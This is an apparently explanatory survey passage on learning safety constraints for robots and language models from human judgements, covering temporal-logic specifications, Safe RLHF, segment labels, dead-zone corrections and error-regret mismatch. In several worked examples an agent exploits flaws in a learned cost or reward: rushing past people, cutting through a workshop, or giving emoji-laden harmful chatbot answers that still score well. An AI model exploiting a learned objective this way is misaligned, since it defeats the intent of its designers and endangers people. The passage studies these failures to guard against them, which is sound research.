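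People made more mistakes when they wrote formulas than when they read them. Students in the later rounds got 23% or 24% of translations into English wrong, and 47% of translations into logic. For the researchers, the figures were 15% and 28%. The most common error in writing was to leave out an "always". Without it, a formula applies only to the first moment of a run. If a designer writes "if a person is within a metre, the speed is below 0.5 m/s" without "always", a robot that starts in an empty corridor satisfies the formula whatever it does afterwards.

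The students all came from one course at one university, and the questions used abstract formulas, with no real system to test them on. Greenman and colleagues warn that testing would not catch every such error, since a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way. Teaching is another remedy, and Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built a tutoring program around these misconceptions in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. The program could well correct the misreading of "until", but people who understand every word of a formula can still overlook a losing plan that satisfies it.

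### Practice, notation and examples

Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. They gave 55 adults a simpler game, in which an agent had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. One group just read the specifications. A second group had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third did the same with software that rejected any path that broke the specification.

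The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The differences were not significant, but with fewer than 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. In the group without software checks, 34% of the paths did not satisfy the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

Three winning paths are weak evidence that every path wins, and drawing them may even have distracted people from the losing ones. One participant used a better method and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could run out of time. Software could help with this search. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people varied trajectories that only just satisfy a formula. For the half-metre rule, the fast pass would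 be a natural candidate because its margin is only 10 cm.

Another remedy is to change the notation. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) divides a long formula into short ones arranged in levels. One of its example tasks is to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in any order, and finally a heart. The standard formula for this task is a long string of conditions, several of which use "until". In the hierarchical version, the top line puts three named steps in order, and the lines below define each step.

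Luo and Liu asked participants to pick which of four English descriptions matched a formula. Accuracy was 65.0% with standard formulas and 86.3% with hierarchical ones, and the average time per question fell from 78 to 47 seconds. The improvement is large, but they recruited only 25 people with a background in science or engineering and excluded five who did badly. The two formulas for each task were also not logically equivalent, so part of the gain may come from differences in what they required.

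Non-experts can do better still with simple specifications. Rani and colleagues had people specify robot tasks as goals and as rewards. They also showed fifteen other participants a correct goal or reward and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. These participants were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, which was not a significant difference, but most found goals easier and more intuitive. The people who wrote specifications also preferred goals and wrote them faster, in 82 seconds on average compared with 149 for a reward, but they got more of the goals wrong. As with the English text in the capture-the-flag study, people's preferences were a poor guide to their accuracy.

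These high scores came from asking people to pick which of three videos fitted a specification. Approving a safety rule is harder, because a person has to make sure that no harmful behaviour fits the rule, without videos showing the possibilities. The tasks in Rani and colleagues' study were also short and predictable, with six or seven facts to keep track of.

A 2026 method does supply examples. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues start with an English description and have a language model turn it into several candidate formulas. A program then looks for concrete cases that satisfy some candidates but not others, and the user accepts or rejects each case without having to read a formula. The method normally discards a candidate once it has conflicted with two of the user's verdicts.

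In one test, 50 online participants used a tool to choose among candidate formulas in linear temporal logic, which the researchers did not expect them to know. They ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people with training wrote correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. This doesn't show that novices with the tool outperform trained people in general, because choosing a formula is easier than writing one, and most of the advantage came from one of the three problems.

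The tests with control groups are more convincing. In one, participants had to find the correct policy for who may read and edit financial and legal documents. Of those who read the candidate policies, 40% chose correctly, compared with 66% and 70% in two groups that judged examples. Another test used patterns for recognising valid dates, and none of the candidates was correct. Only 26% of the people who read the candidates recognised this, compared with 70% and 66% of those who judged examples. Among participants who failed to find the right policy in the policy tests, those who judged examples were more likely to end up with no policy, whereas those who read the candidates tended to choose one that was slightly wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but if it holds up, it matters for safety, because a designer left with no policy at least knows to try again.

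For the corridor robot, one candidate might be the half-metre rule, and another might add a speed limit near people. They classify the fast pass differently, so the program could show it to the designer, who would reject it. But if the language model had left speed out of every candidate, they would all allow the fast pass, and the program would show it to the designer only by chance.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that a language model add a short explanation to each formula, linking every part of it to the original requirement, and also considers timeline pictures. This should help people notice a missing "always". However, the English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment did not measurably improve accuracy, and a model that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation.

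Approving a formula by judging examples is much like labelling a robot's behaviour, because in both cases someone decides whether particular runs are acceptable. People make mistakes about that too, so a formal specification also depends on human judgement when somebody approves it. Approving is harder than labelling, because the approver vouches for every run the formula allows, including those nobody has imagined, while a labeller judges only the run they are shown.

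## How does an agent learn a safety constraint from human judgements?

In the usual method, people compare pairs of trajectories and a training program fits a cost function to their answers. The agent then learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the learned cost within a limit.

### From comparisons to costs

Researchers show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which is safer. The learned cost function c is usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The cost of a whole trajectory is the discounted sum

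C(A) = Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ).

With σ(x) short for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley-Terry model predicts the person's answer as

P(A safer than B) = σ(C(B) − C(A)).

The network starts with arbitrary costs, so its first predictions are poor. The program improves them by reducing the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers:

L = −average of [μ log P(A safer than B) + (1 − μ) log P(B safer than A)].

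Here μ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and the average is over all comparisons. Each comparison contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's answer. This is about 0.05 if the probability was 95% and about 3 if it was 5%.

Suppose the corridor robot's fast pass and slow pass both start with a cost of 0, and someone says the slow pass is safer. The model gave that answer a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.69. With a step size of 1, the program raises the cost of the fast pass by 0.5 and lowers the cost of the slow pass by 0.5. The predicted probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. In a neural network, this adjustment also shifts the costs of similar trajectories, which is how trajectories that nobody has judged get their costs.

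If everyone always chose the slow pass, the program could keep reducing the loss by widening the gap forever. A small penalty on large costs prevents this.

### Where the limit comes from

Now add a run in which the robot waits until the person has left the corridor. Out of 100 people, 95 say the slow pass is safer than the fast pass, and 73 say waiting is safer than the slow pass. The costs that fit these answers best put the fast pass 3 above the slow pass, and the slow pass 1 above waiting. Many sets of costs have these gaps:

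| Waiting | Slow pass | Fast pass | Runs with a cost of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | Waiting |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | Waiting and the slow pass |
| −5 | −4 | −1 | All three |

All three rows predict the same answers, but with a limit of zero, the agent in the first row must always wait, while the agent in the last row may always rush past.

Safety labels settle the matter. Because Li and colleagues treat a label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly on the limit, with a cost of zero, the chance that a person calls A safe is σ(−C(A)). The program adds a second cross-entropy term to the loss:

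−average of [ε log σ(−C(A)) + (1 − ε) log σ(C(A))],

where ε is 1 if the person called A safe and 0 if they called it unsafe. Nobody has to describe the imaginary trajectory or know what it looks like.

If 73 of the 100 people call the slow pass safe, its cost must be −1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Only the middle row matches that cost. The model then predicts that 88 people would call waiting safe and 12 would call the fast pass safe, even though nobody has labelled either run.

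These predictions assume that comparisons and labels share one scale, which may not be true. If 99 out of 100 people called waiting safe, the labels would imply a cost of about −4.6, but the comparisons put its cost only 1 below that of the slow pass. The program would have to compromise between the two, even though people could reasonably think that waiting is obviously safe and also only slightly safer than a slow pass.

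### Training the policy

The learned cost function and a limit of zero now take the place of c and d in the constrained Markov decision process. Training uses the same adjustable penalty λ as before, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises E[R] − λE[C], its expected total reward minus λ times its expected learned cost, and after each round the program updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α E[C]).

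Here α is the step size, so λ rises while the expected learned cost is above zero.

Suppose the fast pass earns a reward of 10, the slow pass 8 and waiting 3, and their learned costs are 2, −1 and −2. Let α be 0.1, and assume that the agent finds the best policy for each value of λ. When λ is 0, the agent always makes the fast pass, whose cost of 2 raises λ by 0.2 at each update. After four updates λ is 0.8. The fast pass is now worth 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 and the slow pass 8 + 0.8 = 8.8, so the agent switches to the slow pass. The slow pass's cost of −1 lowers λ by 0.1 at each update, so after two updates λ is 0.6 and the fast pass is worth more again.

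From then on, the agent makes one fast pass for every two slow ones. Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the best policy under this constraint has the same proportions. The robot rushes past people in a third of its runs, although 88% of people would call that unsafe. The constraint allows this because a slow pass has a negative cost, so two slow passes offset one fast pass. An ordinary cost function would usually give safe behaviour a cost of zero, so slow passes could not offset fast ones.

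The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so it may soon produce runs unlike any that people have judged. Li and colleagues therefore fit the cost function to existing judgements first, then update it with small batches of new judgements as the policy improves. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, an agent trained only with the existing judgements ended with a true cost of 22.7, compared with 18.5 with the updates. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, their training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for the learned constraint.

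### Two questions for language models

The best-known application of the method is to language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF treats a whole answer as a single action, so the cost function scores the question and answer together, with no costs to add up over time.

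In ordinary RLHF, people judge only which answer is better. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. To choose the better answer, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different people will weigh them differently. The researchers therefore collected the two judgements separately. They trained a reward function on comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost function on safety labels and comparisons of harmfulness.

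People agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The gain was modest, and they still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons. Separating the judgements had a larger effect on training. A model trained on overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than that of a model trained on separate judgements.

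The people giving these judgements had detailed instructions to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". Of about 200 candidates, the researchers kept 70 who matched at least 90% of an answer key. The researchers also checked a sample from every batch and required 90% agreement with their own judgements. The cost function therefore learned from people the researchers had trained, and the instructions contained much of the safety specification.

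Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a learned cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that. They instead limited the expected cost and added a constant d, giving the constraint E[C] + d ≤ 0. A larger d reduces how much safe answers can offset harmful ones. With d at 1, the corridor robot in the example would make the slow pass every time. The human judgements do not determine d, so the designer has to choose it.

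The researchers trained the model in three rounds, and before the second and third they searched for new questions that still drew harmful answers. On their test questions, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The adjustable penalty seems to have contributed, because none of the seven fixed penalties they tried, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well in GPT-4 evaluations.

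A cost based only on safety labels reduced harm much less than one that also used comparisons. This is probably because labels only separate safe answers from unsafe ones, while comparisons also rank the unsafe answers, so the program is rewarded for making a very unsafe answer less unsafe.

The fall to 2.5% is good evidence that a model can learn a constraint from human judgements. It is weaker evidence that the model became less harmful, because training and testing used the same kind of label. The test would not have detected a danger outside the 14 categories, and an answer that broke the rule on controversial politics may not have hurt anyone.

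Later work has mostly changed the method of enforcing the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and develops a version that gives one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. Both methods still depend on a learned cost to represent harm.

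### Finding the unsafe moment

Labelling a robot's whole run unsafe does not identify which actions were dangerous, and there may be only three among a thousand. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called RLSF. A person watches a whole trajectory, then labels each segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it. Safe states have a cost of 0 and unsafe states have a cost of 1.

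By that rule, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its moments is safe. This is awkward for long segments. If each of 1,000 moments is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004, and numbers that close to zero make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues use a cruder rule that avoids the product. The program gives every moment the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the moments. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state approaches

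p(safe) = g / (g + b),

where g is how often the state appears in safe segments and b is how often it appears in unsafe ones. A state gets a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half.

Suppose the corridor robot starts every run at its charger, and people label each run as a whole, marking 60 of 100 unsafe. The charger then appears in 40 safe runs and 60 unsafe ones, so its safety estimate is 0.4 and it gets a cost of 1, even though nothing dangerous happens there. A position right behind someone's back, if it is unsafe, appears only in unsafe runs and gets an estimate of 0.

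With correct labels, the method can mistake a safe state for an unsafe one but never the reverse. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost, though their proof assumes that the labels cover every state. However, the agent may avoid harmless states. Raising the limit can compensate for this, and did improve rewards in one task, but the right amount depends on the true costs, which are unknown.

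In the RLSF experiments, a script that knew the true cost supplied the labels. RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best agent with known costs in 7 of 11 simulated tasks. However, in the hardest navigation tasks and the driving simulator, the script labelled every moment, so RLSF did not have to work out which moments in a longer segment were unsafe. The obstacles in these navigation tasks were so small that the agent touched them only briefly. In the driving simulator, an untrained agent drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

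Li and colleagues later ran RLSF with segment labels on a similar navigation task. The agent earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent that was given the costs, and its true cost was 8 when the limit was 20. They suspect the method overestimated the costs. Labelling longer segments saves people work, but here it appears to have made the agent very cautious.

RLSF saves work in another way, which the results support better. It requests labels only for trajectories that contain enough states unlike those already labelled, so requests become rarer as training goes on. With about 2,000 labelled trajectories, this method worked better than choosing trajectories at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about.

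A person could also explain what was wrong, for example that the robot came up behind someone who had not seen it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines preferences with such justifications.

### How much worse?

A comparison shows which trajectory someone considers safer but not by how much. For example, a self-driving car should avoid both pedestrians and overhanging branches, but hitting a pedestrian is far worse. People who compare its runs may still be as unanimous in preferring a run that avoids a branch to one that hits it as they are when the obstacle is a pedestrian.

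Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, add the missing information. An expert sorts demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and estimates how the gaps between the groups compare. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, the sorting alone yields 10,800 comparisons, because every member of a better group beats every member of a worse one. The probability for each comparison becomes

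P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B) − m),

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties for violations, and m is a margin for that pair of groups. With a margin of 0, a lead of 3 predicts the expert's answer with 95% probability. With a margin of 2, the same lead gives only 73%, so the program has to find penalties that widen the lead to 5.

The program starts with a guess about which features of the environment carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. It then changes one part of the guess at random. The program always keeps a change that makes the expert's ranking more probable, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. Repeating this many times produces a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one, which would help a designer see where there is little evidence.

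In a simulated test, the penalty was 10 points for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. Without margins, the program identified both regions but underestimated how bad the red one was. Its estimates improved considerably with margins that set the gap between bad and very bad at about four times the gap between good and bad. However, Papadimitriou and Brown took that ratio from the true penalties. A real expert would have to estimate it, which is much harder than judging that one behaviour is worse than another.

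Another experiment tested whether the program could find the position of a forbidden zone in a running task. Its mean squared error was 0.07, compared with about 70 for an earlier method that learns from demonstrations alone. The comparison is not quite even, because the new method had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the older one had 200 good ones, some of which broke the constraint. Still, bad examples help show where a boundary lies, and an expert can often supply them easily in simulation.

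This method produces penalties to subtract from the reward, with no separate limit, so an agent trained on them can enter the red region whenever that would gain it more than 100 points. But a designer can check a penalty of 100 for the red region much more easily than the weights of a neural network. Stating the severity directly also addresses a weakness of the plain Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Li and colleagues, tends to underestimate expected cost when a few runs are far worse than the rest.

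### Learning without a cost function

Errors in a learned cost function can build up over a long task, because the agent relies on the function for hundreds of decisions. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train the policy directly on the human judgements instead of learning a cost function. Their method, PreSa, works offline, so it trains on a fixed collection of recorded segments and the agent tries nothing out during training. People compare pairs of segments by how well the agent did the task, and label each segment individually as safe or unsafe.

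PreSa starts with a reference policy that imitates the recordings. It then gives each segment a score:

S = Σ γᵗ β log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)),

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action in that state, π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) is the same probability for the reference policy, and β is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the old one to behave as in the recording. The probability that the segment is safe is taken to be σ(S − z), where z is the average score of all segments.

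For example, in a segment of three steps, with β and γ at 1 and z at 0, if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action, the score is log 8 and the probability is 8/9, or 89%. That is good if the segment is safe, but if it is unsafe, the policy has moved in the wrong direction. The constraint requires the average probability of the correct label to be at least δ, a number close to 1. Within that constraint, the program makes the segments that people preferred for the task more likely, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims.

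Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, computing the preferences and labels from the true rewards and costs. Its average cost was within the limit on 31 tasks, compared with about a dozen for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to robots. On the other seven, PreSa sometimes exceeded the limit by a lot, and a hopping robot had nearly six times the permitted cost.

In a small driving test, people gave the judgements and later rated the trained agents. They considered 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 77% for an agent trained on overall preferences and 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. Like the language model results, this favours asking about task and safety separately. But each method had only about 30 runs per task, so the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be chance.

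A learned cost function can be reused on another robot. Chirra and colleagues took the costs learned with a simple rolling robot and used them to train a four-legged one on the same tasks, with no new labels. The four-legged robot did about as well as one trained on the true costs. PreSa uses human judgements to train a single robot's policy without learning a cost function, so another robot would need training on recordings of its own.

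### What the designer still specifies

All of these methods save the designer from writing a cost function by hand, but each requires other decisions:

| Method | What people provide | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons and safety labels for whole trajectories | The task reward |
| Dai and colleagues | Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, and safety labels | The categories of harm, the instructions and the constant d |
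| Chirra and colleagues | Safety labels for segments | The task reward, the cost limit and the length of a segment |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | Demonstrations sorted into groups, and the relative gaps between groups | The task reward, and the features or general form of the constraint |
| Gong and colleagues | Task comparisons and safety labels for segments | The length of a segment and the required accuracy δ |

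Some of these numbers have a large effect. When Gong and colleagues raised δ from 0.55 to 0.95 in a task with a simulated drone, the drone's cost fell from 2.2 times the limit to 0.7 times. But δ measures how well the policy sorts recorded segments, and nobody could predict the drone's cost from it.

The designer also decides what counts as the task and what counts as safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that Safe RLHF and methods that infer constraints from demonstrations both need this division, and instead tries to learn from preferences that mix unknown goals. The division is easy for an office robot, because a collision can injure someone while a late parcel is only a nuisance. But if the robot carries blood to an operating theatre, a late delivery can also injure someone, and a designer who treats speed as part of the task is telling people to ignore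 that danger when they judge safety.

A less obvious decision is what information to give the cost function. The corridor robot's state contains its own position and speed and the person's position, but not which way the person is facing. People watching a recording can see that the person's back is turned, and may call a run unsafe for that reason. A cost function that depends only on the state has to give the same cost to an identical run past someone who is watching the robot approach. More judgements would not correct this, because the network never receives the direction the person is facing. The designer would have to notice the omission and add the direction to the state, much as whoever wrote the half-metre rule had to notice the missing speed limit.

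## Does the learned constraint match the one people meant?

A cost function learned from comparisons can rank every trajectory correctly and still permit dangerous behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot waits in one run, passes someone slowly in a second, brushes against a bag in a third and knocks a person over in a fourth. The true costs of these runs are 0, 1, 2 and 50, and the learned costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so both rank the runs in the same order. If a policy produces the four runs equally often, its expected cost is 13.25 under the true costs but only 1.5 under the learned ones. With a limit of 5 on expected cost, the policy would satisfy the learned constraint despite violating the true one.

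Safety labels provide only limited help. Only the fourth run is above the limit, so labels would push its learned cost above 5, say to 7. The model would then rank and classify all four runs correctly, but their average learned cost would still be only 2.5. Expected cost depends on how bad the worst runs are, and people don't provide that information when they judge a run "worse" or "unsafe".

### When comparisons reveal size

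Comparisons can show how much better one trajectory is than another, but only if people sometimes choose the worse one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a program could learn from an unlimited number of comparisons. If people always choose the better trajectory, the program can learn only the order of the trajectories. If they make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the program can also use the frequency of those mistakes to work out how much better one trajectory is than another. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise in people's choices and on having unlimited data.

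Comparisons give little information about how much worse a disaster is than a minor harm, because nearly all the answers agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 produces one dissenting answer in about 149, and a gap of 10 produces one in about 22,000. The gap of 48 between brushing a bag and knocking someone over would produce one in 7 × 10²⁰. A designer who collects 100 unanimous answers therefore has almost no evidence about which of these gaps is right.

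Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give an approximate formula for the problem:

error in the gap ≈ error in the probability / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that people prefer the better option. Suppose the program's estimate of p is wrong by 0.1 percentage points. If the true gap is 1, the resulting error is about 0.005. If the gap is 5, the error is 0.15, and if the gap is 10, it is about 22, or more than twice the gap itself.

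Their algorithm for language models avoids this problem by comparing new answers with those of a recently improved model. This keeps the gaps in reward small, so the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards. But the algorithm looks for the best answer, which it can find without an exact measure of how bad the worst ones are. A limit on expected cost requires that measure. A designer could in principle measure a large gap in small steps, but this would take runs at every level of severity between a brushed bag and an injury.

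The same problem arises with language models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. As with the branch and the pedestrian, people would choose almost unanimously in both cases. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so the program cannot even measure how often people would disagree.

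They also proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Imagine model A gives better medical advice, model B spells better, and they are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Both would provide the same comparisons, so any such method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they like less.

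Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and labelling took roughly 6–10% longer than with plain comparisons. In one test, labellers also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and the answers were mostly ordinary chatbot answers. People would probably find it much harder to say consistently how much they would pay to avoid being knocked over by a robot.

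### The dead zone

Li and colleagues argue that safety costs are usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. One accident often leads to another, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be in a hazardous place. They found that the standard Bradley-Terry model learns a more symmetric distribution of costs and so underestimates the expected cost.

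Their correction changes the part of the loss that comes from safety labels:

−average of [ε log σ(−C(A)) + (1 − ε) log σ(C(A) − δ)],

where ε is again 1 for a "safe" label and 0 for an "unsafe" one. The new element is δ, a positive number that the program subtracts from the cost of an unsafe trajectory before it checks the fit. Suppose δ is 1 and an unsafe trajectory has a learned cost of 1. Without δ, the model gives the "unsafe" label a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With δ, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, so the program pushes the cost up almost twice as hard. Li and colleagues call the range between 0 and δ the dead zone, because it is no longer enough for an unsafe trajectory to have a cost just above the limit.

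They proved that if training starts from the same costs and uses the same step size, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The proof treats each trajectory separately, whereas in a neural network a change to one cost also changes others. It also doesn't show that the higher costs are correct. In the setting of the proof, the increase is at most δ, however severe the harm. With δ at 1, the learned cost of knocking someone over would rise from 7 to at most 8 and the average from 2.5 to 2.75, still well within the limit of 5.

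The correction worked much better in simulation than this example suggests. Li and colleagues tested it on navigation tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for each collision. In Goal, it drives to a series of targets past obstacles. In Push, it also has to move a box, and in Button, it has to press the correct button while some of the obstacles move. Scripts that knew the true costs supplied the judgements. The table shows the average true cost of a run, with the reward in brackets:

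| Task and cost limit | Agent given the true costs | Standard model | With the dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 18.50 (23.41) | 8.20 (5.78) |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 34.86 (3.20) | 20.05 (1.07) |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 37.51 (8.73) | 4.26 (−2.01) |

The agent trained with the standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks. On Button, its true cost was 27% over the limit, but its learned cost was −0.51, below the learned limit of 0, so the training program could not detect the violation. This is the same failure as in the four corridor runs, but in a real training process. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the standard model correctly classified 82% of Button trajectories as safe or unsafe, compared with 80% for the model with the dead zone.

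The agents with the dead zone stayed within all three limits. On Goal and Button, they earned almost as much reward as the agents with the true costs, but on Push they earned about a third less. RLSF, the segment-label method of Chirra and colleagues, was far too cautious on all three tasks. On Goal, its learned cost was 89.5, about eleven times the true cost, and on Button it earned negative reward.

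The standard model did better in three running tasks, where the cost comes from exceeding a set speed. Its true costs were 4.91, 5.58 and 5.89, against a limit of 5. How much the model underestimates cost therefore seems to depend on the task.

The size of the dead zone, δ, matters a good deal. On Goal, the true cost fell from 28.05 with δ at 0 to 27.46 at 0.1, 18.50 at 1 and 16.49 at 2. The largest value overcorrected, and the reward fell from 23.41 to 22.51. On Push, raising δ from 1 to 2 lowered the cost from 34.86 to 30.91 and the reward from 3.20 to 2.96. A cautious designer might accept these losses in reward. However, on Goal the distribution of learned costs also moved further from the true one, with a standard measure of the distance rising from 16.8 to 29.1. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 87% to 88%, so it was again a poor guide to whether the learned costs were the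 right size.

Li and colleagues could see that 1 was a good value because they had the true costs, which a designer learning an unknown constraint doesn't have. During policy training, Li and colleagues' program adjusts δ to match the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe to the share that the labeller calls unsafe. The designer can observe the labeller's share, but it doesn't depend on how serious the unsafe runs are.

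They acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency, and they also tested it with some of the preference labels corrupted. With 10% noise on Goal, the dead-zone model's distance from the true distribution grew from 16.8 to 36.8, still better than the standard model's 60.1. With 30% noise, it was slightly worse than the standard model, at 82.8 against 79.6. In a driving task, the two were about equal even with clean labels. Noise-free scripts also make the task harder in one way, because their choices contain none of the informative mistakes that the Bradley-Terry model relies on. But when two runs differ by 10 or more collisions, even people who fitted the model perfectly would hardly ever make such a mistake.

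Changing the constraint may be a better solution than correcting the sizes of the costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes comparing the whole distribution of a language model's costs with that of a reference model, and requiring that the trained model be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This condition depends only on the order of the costs, so a cost function with the right order but the wrong sizes would be enough to check it. But it guarantees only that the trained model is at least as safe as the reference, which could itself be dangerous.

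### Low error, bad policy

A learned function can also be badly wrong about runs that people hardly ever saw. This can lead to what Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a LessWrong post about their conference paper, call error-regret mismatch, where a learned reward has a low average error on its training data but the policy that maximises it is very bad. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. Their results are about rewards, but they bear on learned costs because an agent that maximises r − λc is maximising a partly learned reward.

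Suppose the corridor robot can also take a shortcut through a workshop where people use power tools. The true reward in this example already includes a penalty for danger:

| Route | Share of judged runs | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pass | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| Fast pass | 39.5% | 4 | 4 |
| Workshop | 0.5% | 0 | 11 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 99.5% of the judged runs, and its average error is 0.055 points, or 0.55% of the range of true rewards. But the agent that maximises this learned reward always drives through the workshop and has a regret of 1.

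An average error below 0.5% of the range would rule this out, because the workshop's learned reward would then be too low to match the slow pass's. If only one judged run in a million went through the workshop, the error would have to be below 0.0001%. Fluri and colleagues proved more generally that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the training data give every state-action pair some probability. The error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest pair, which is usually infeasible because realistic environments have so many states and actions.

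If a designer instead fixes the permitted error in advance, the guarantee fails whenever the states and actions used by some bad policy together make up less than that share of the data. Collecting different data may not help. Suppose the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that share no states or actions. They cannot each account for more than 1% of the data, so at least one is always poorly covered.

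A chatbot has a huge number of such policies. Its training data may contain many harmful answers in plain English but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward function could wrongly give the emoji versions high scores with almost no effect on its average error. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Fluri and colleagues proved that this penalty does not remove the problem if the original model was unlikely enough to give the bad answers.

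These worst-case results show that a bad reward function can fit the data, not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues call them only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. A neural network that has learned to penalise coming close to people in the corridor may well do the same in the workshop. However, the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, so it is unusually likely to find the network's mistakes. New judgements can correct these, as they did when Li and colleagues updated their cost function during training. But the robot must make some workshop runs before people can judge them, which is acceptable only if the workshop is simulated.

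### Guarantees from safety labels

One way to avoid this is to forbid any action whose safety the labels leave uncertain. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can learn from "safe" and "unsafe" labels without taking an unsafe action, even during training.

Their method, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate rules that each classify every action in every state as safe or unsafe. It discards any rule that contradicts a label. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe. If the rules disagreed about entering the workshop, the robot would stay out, whereas an agent with a single learned reward would act on the network's best estimate.

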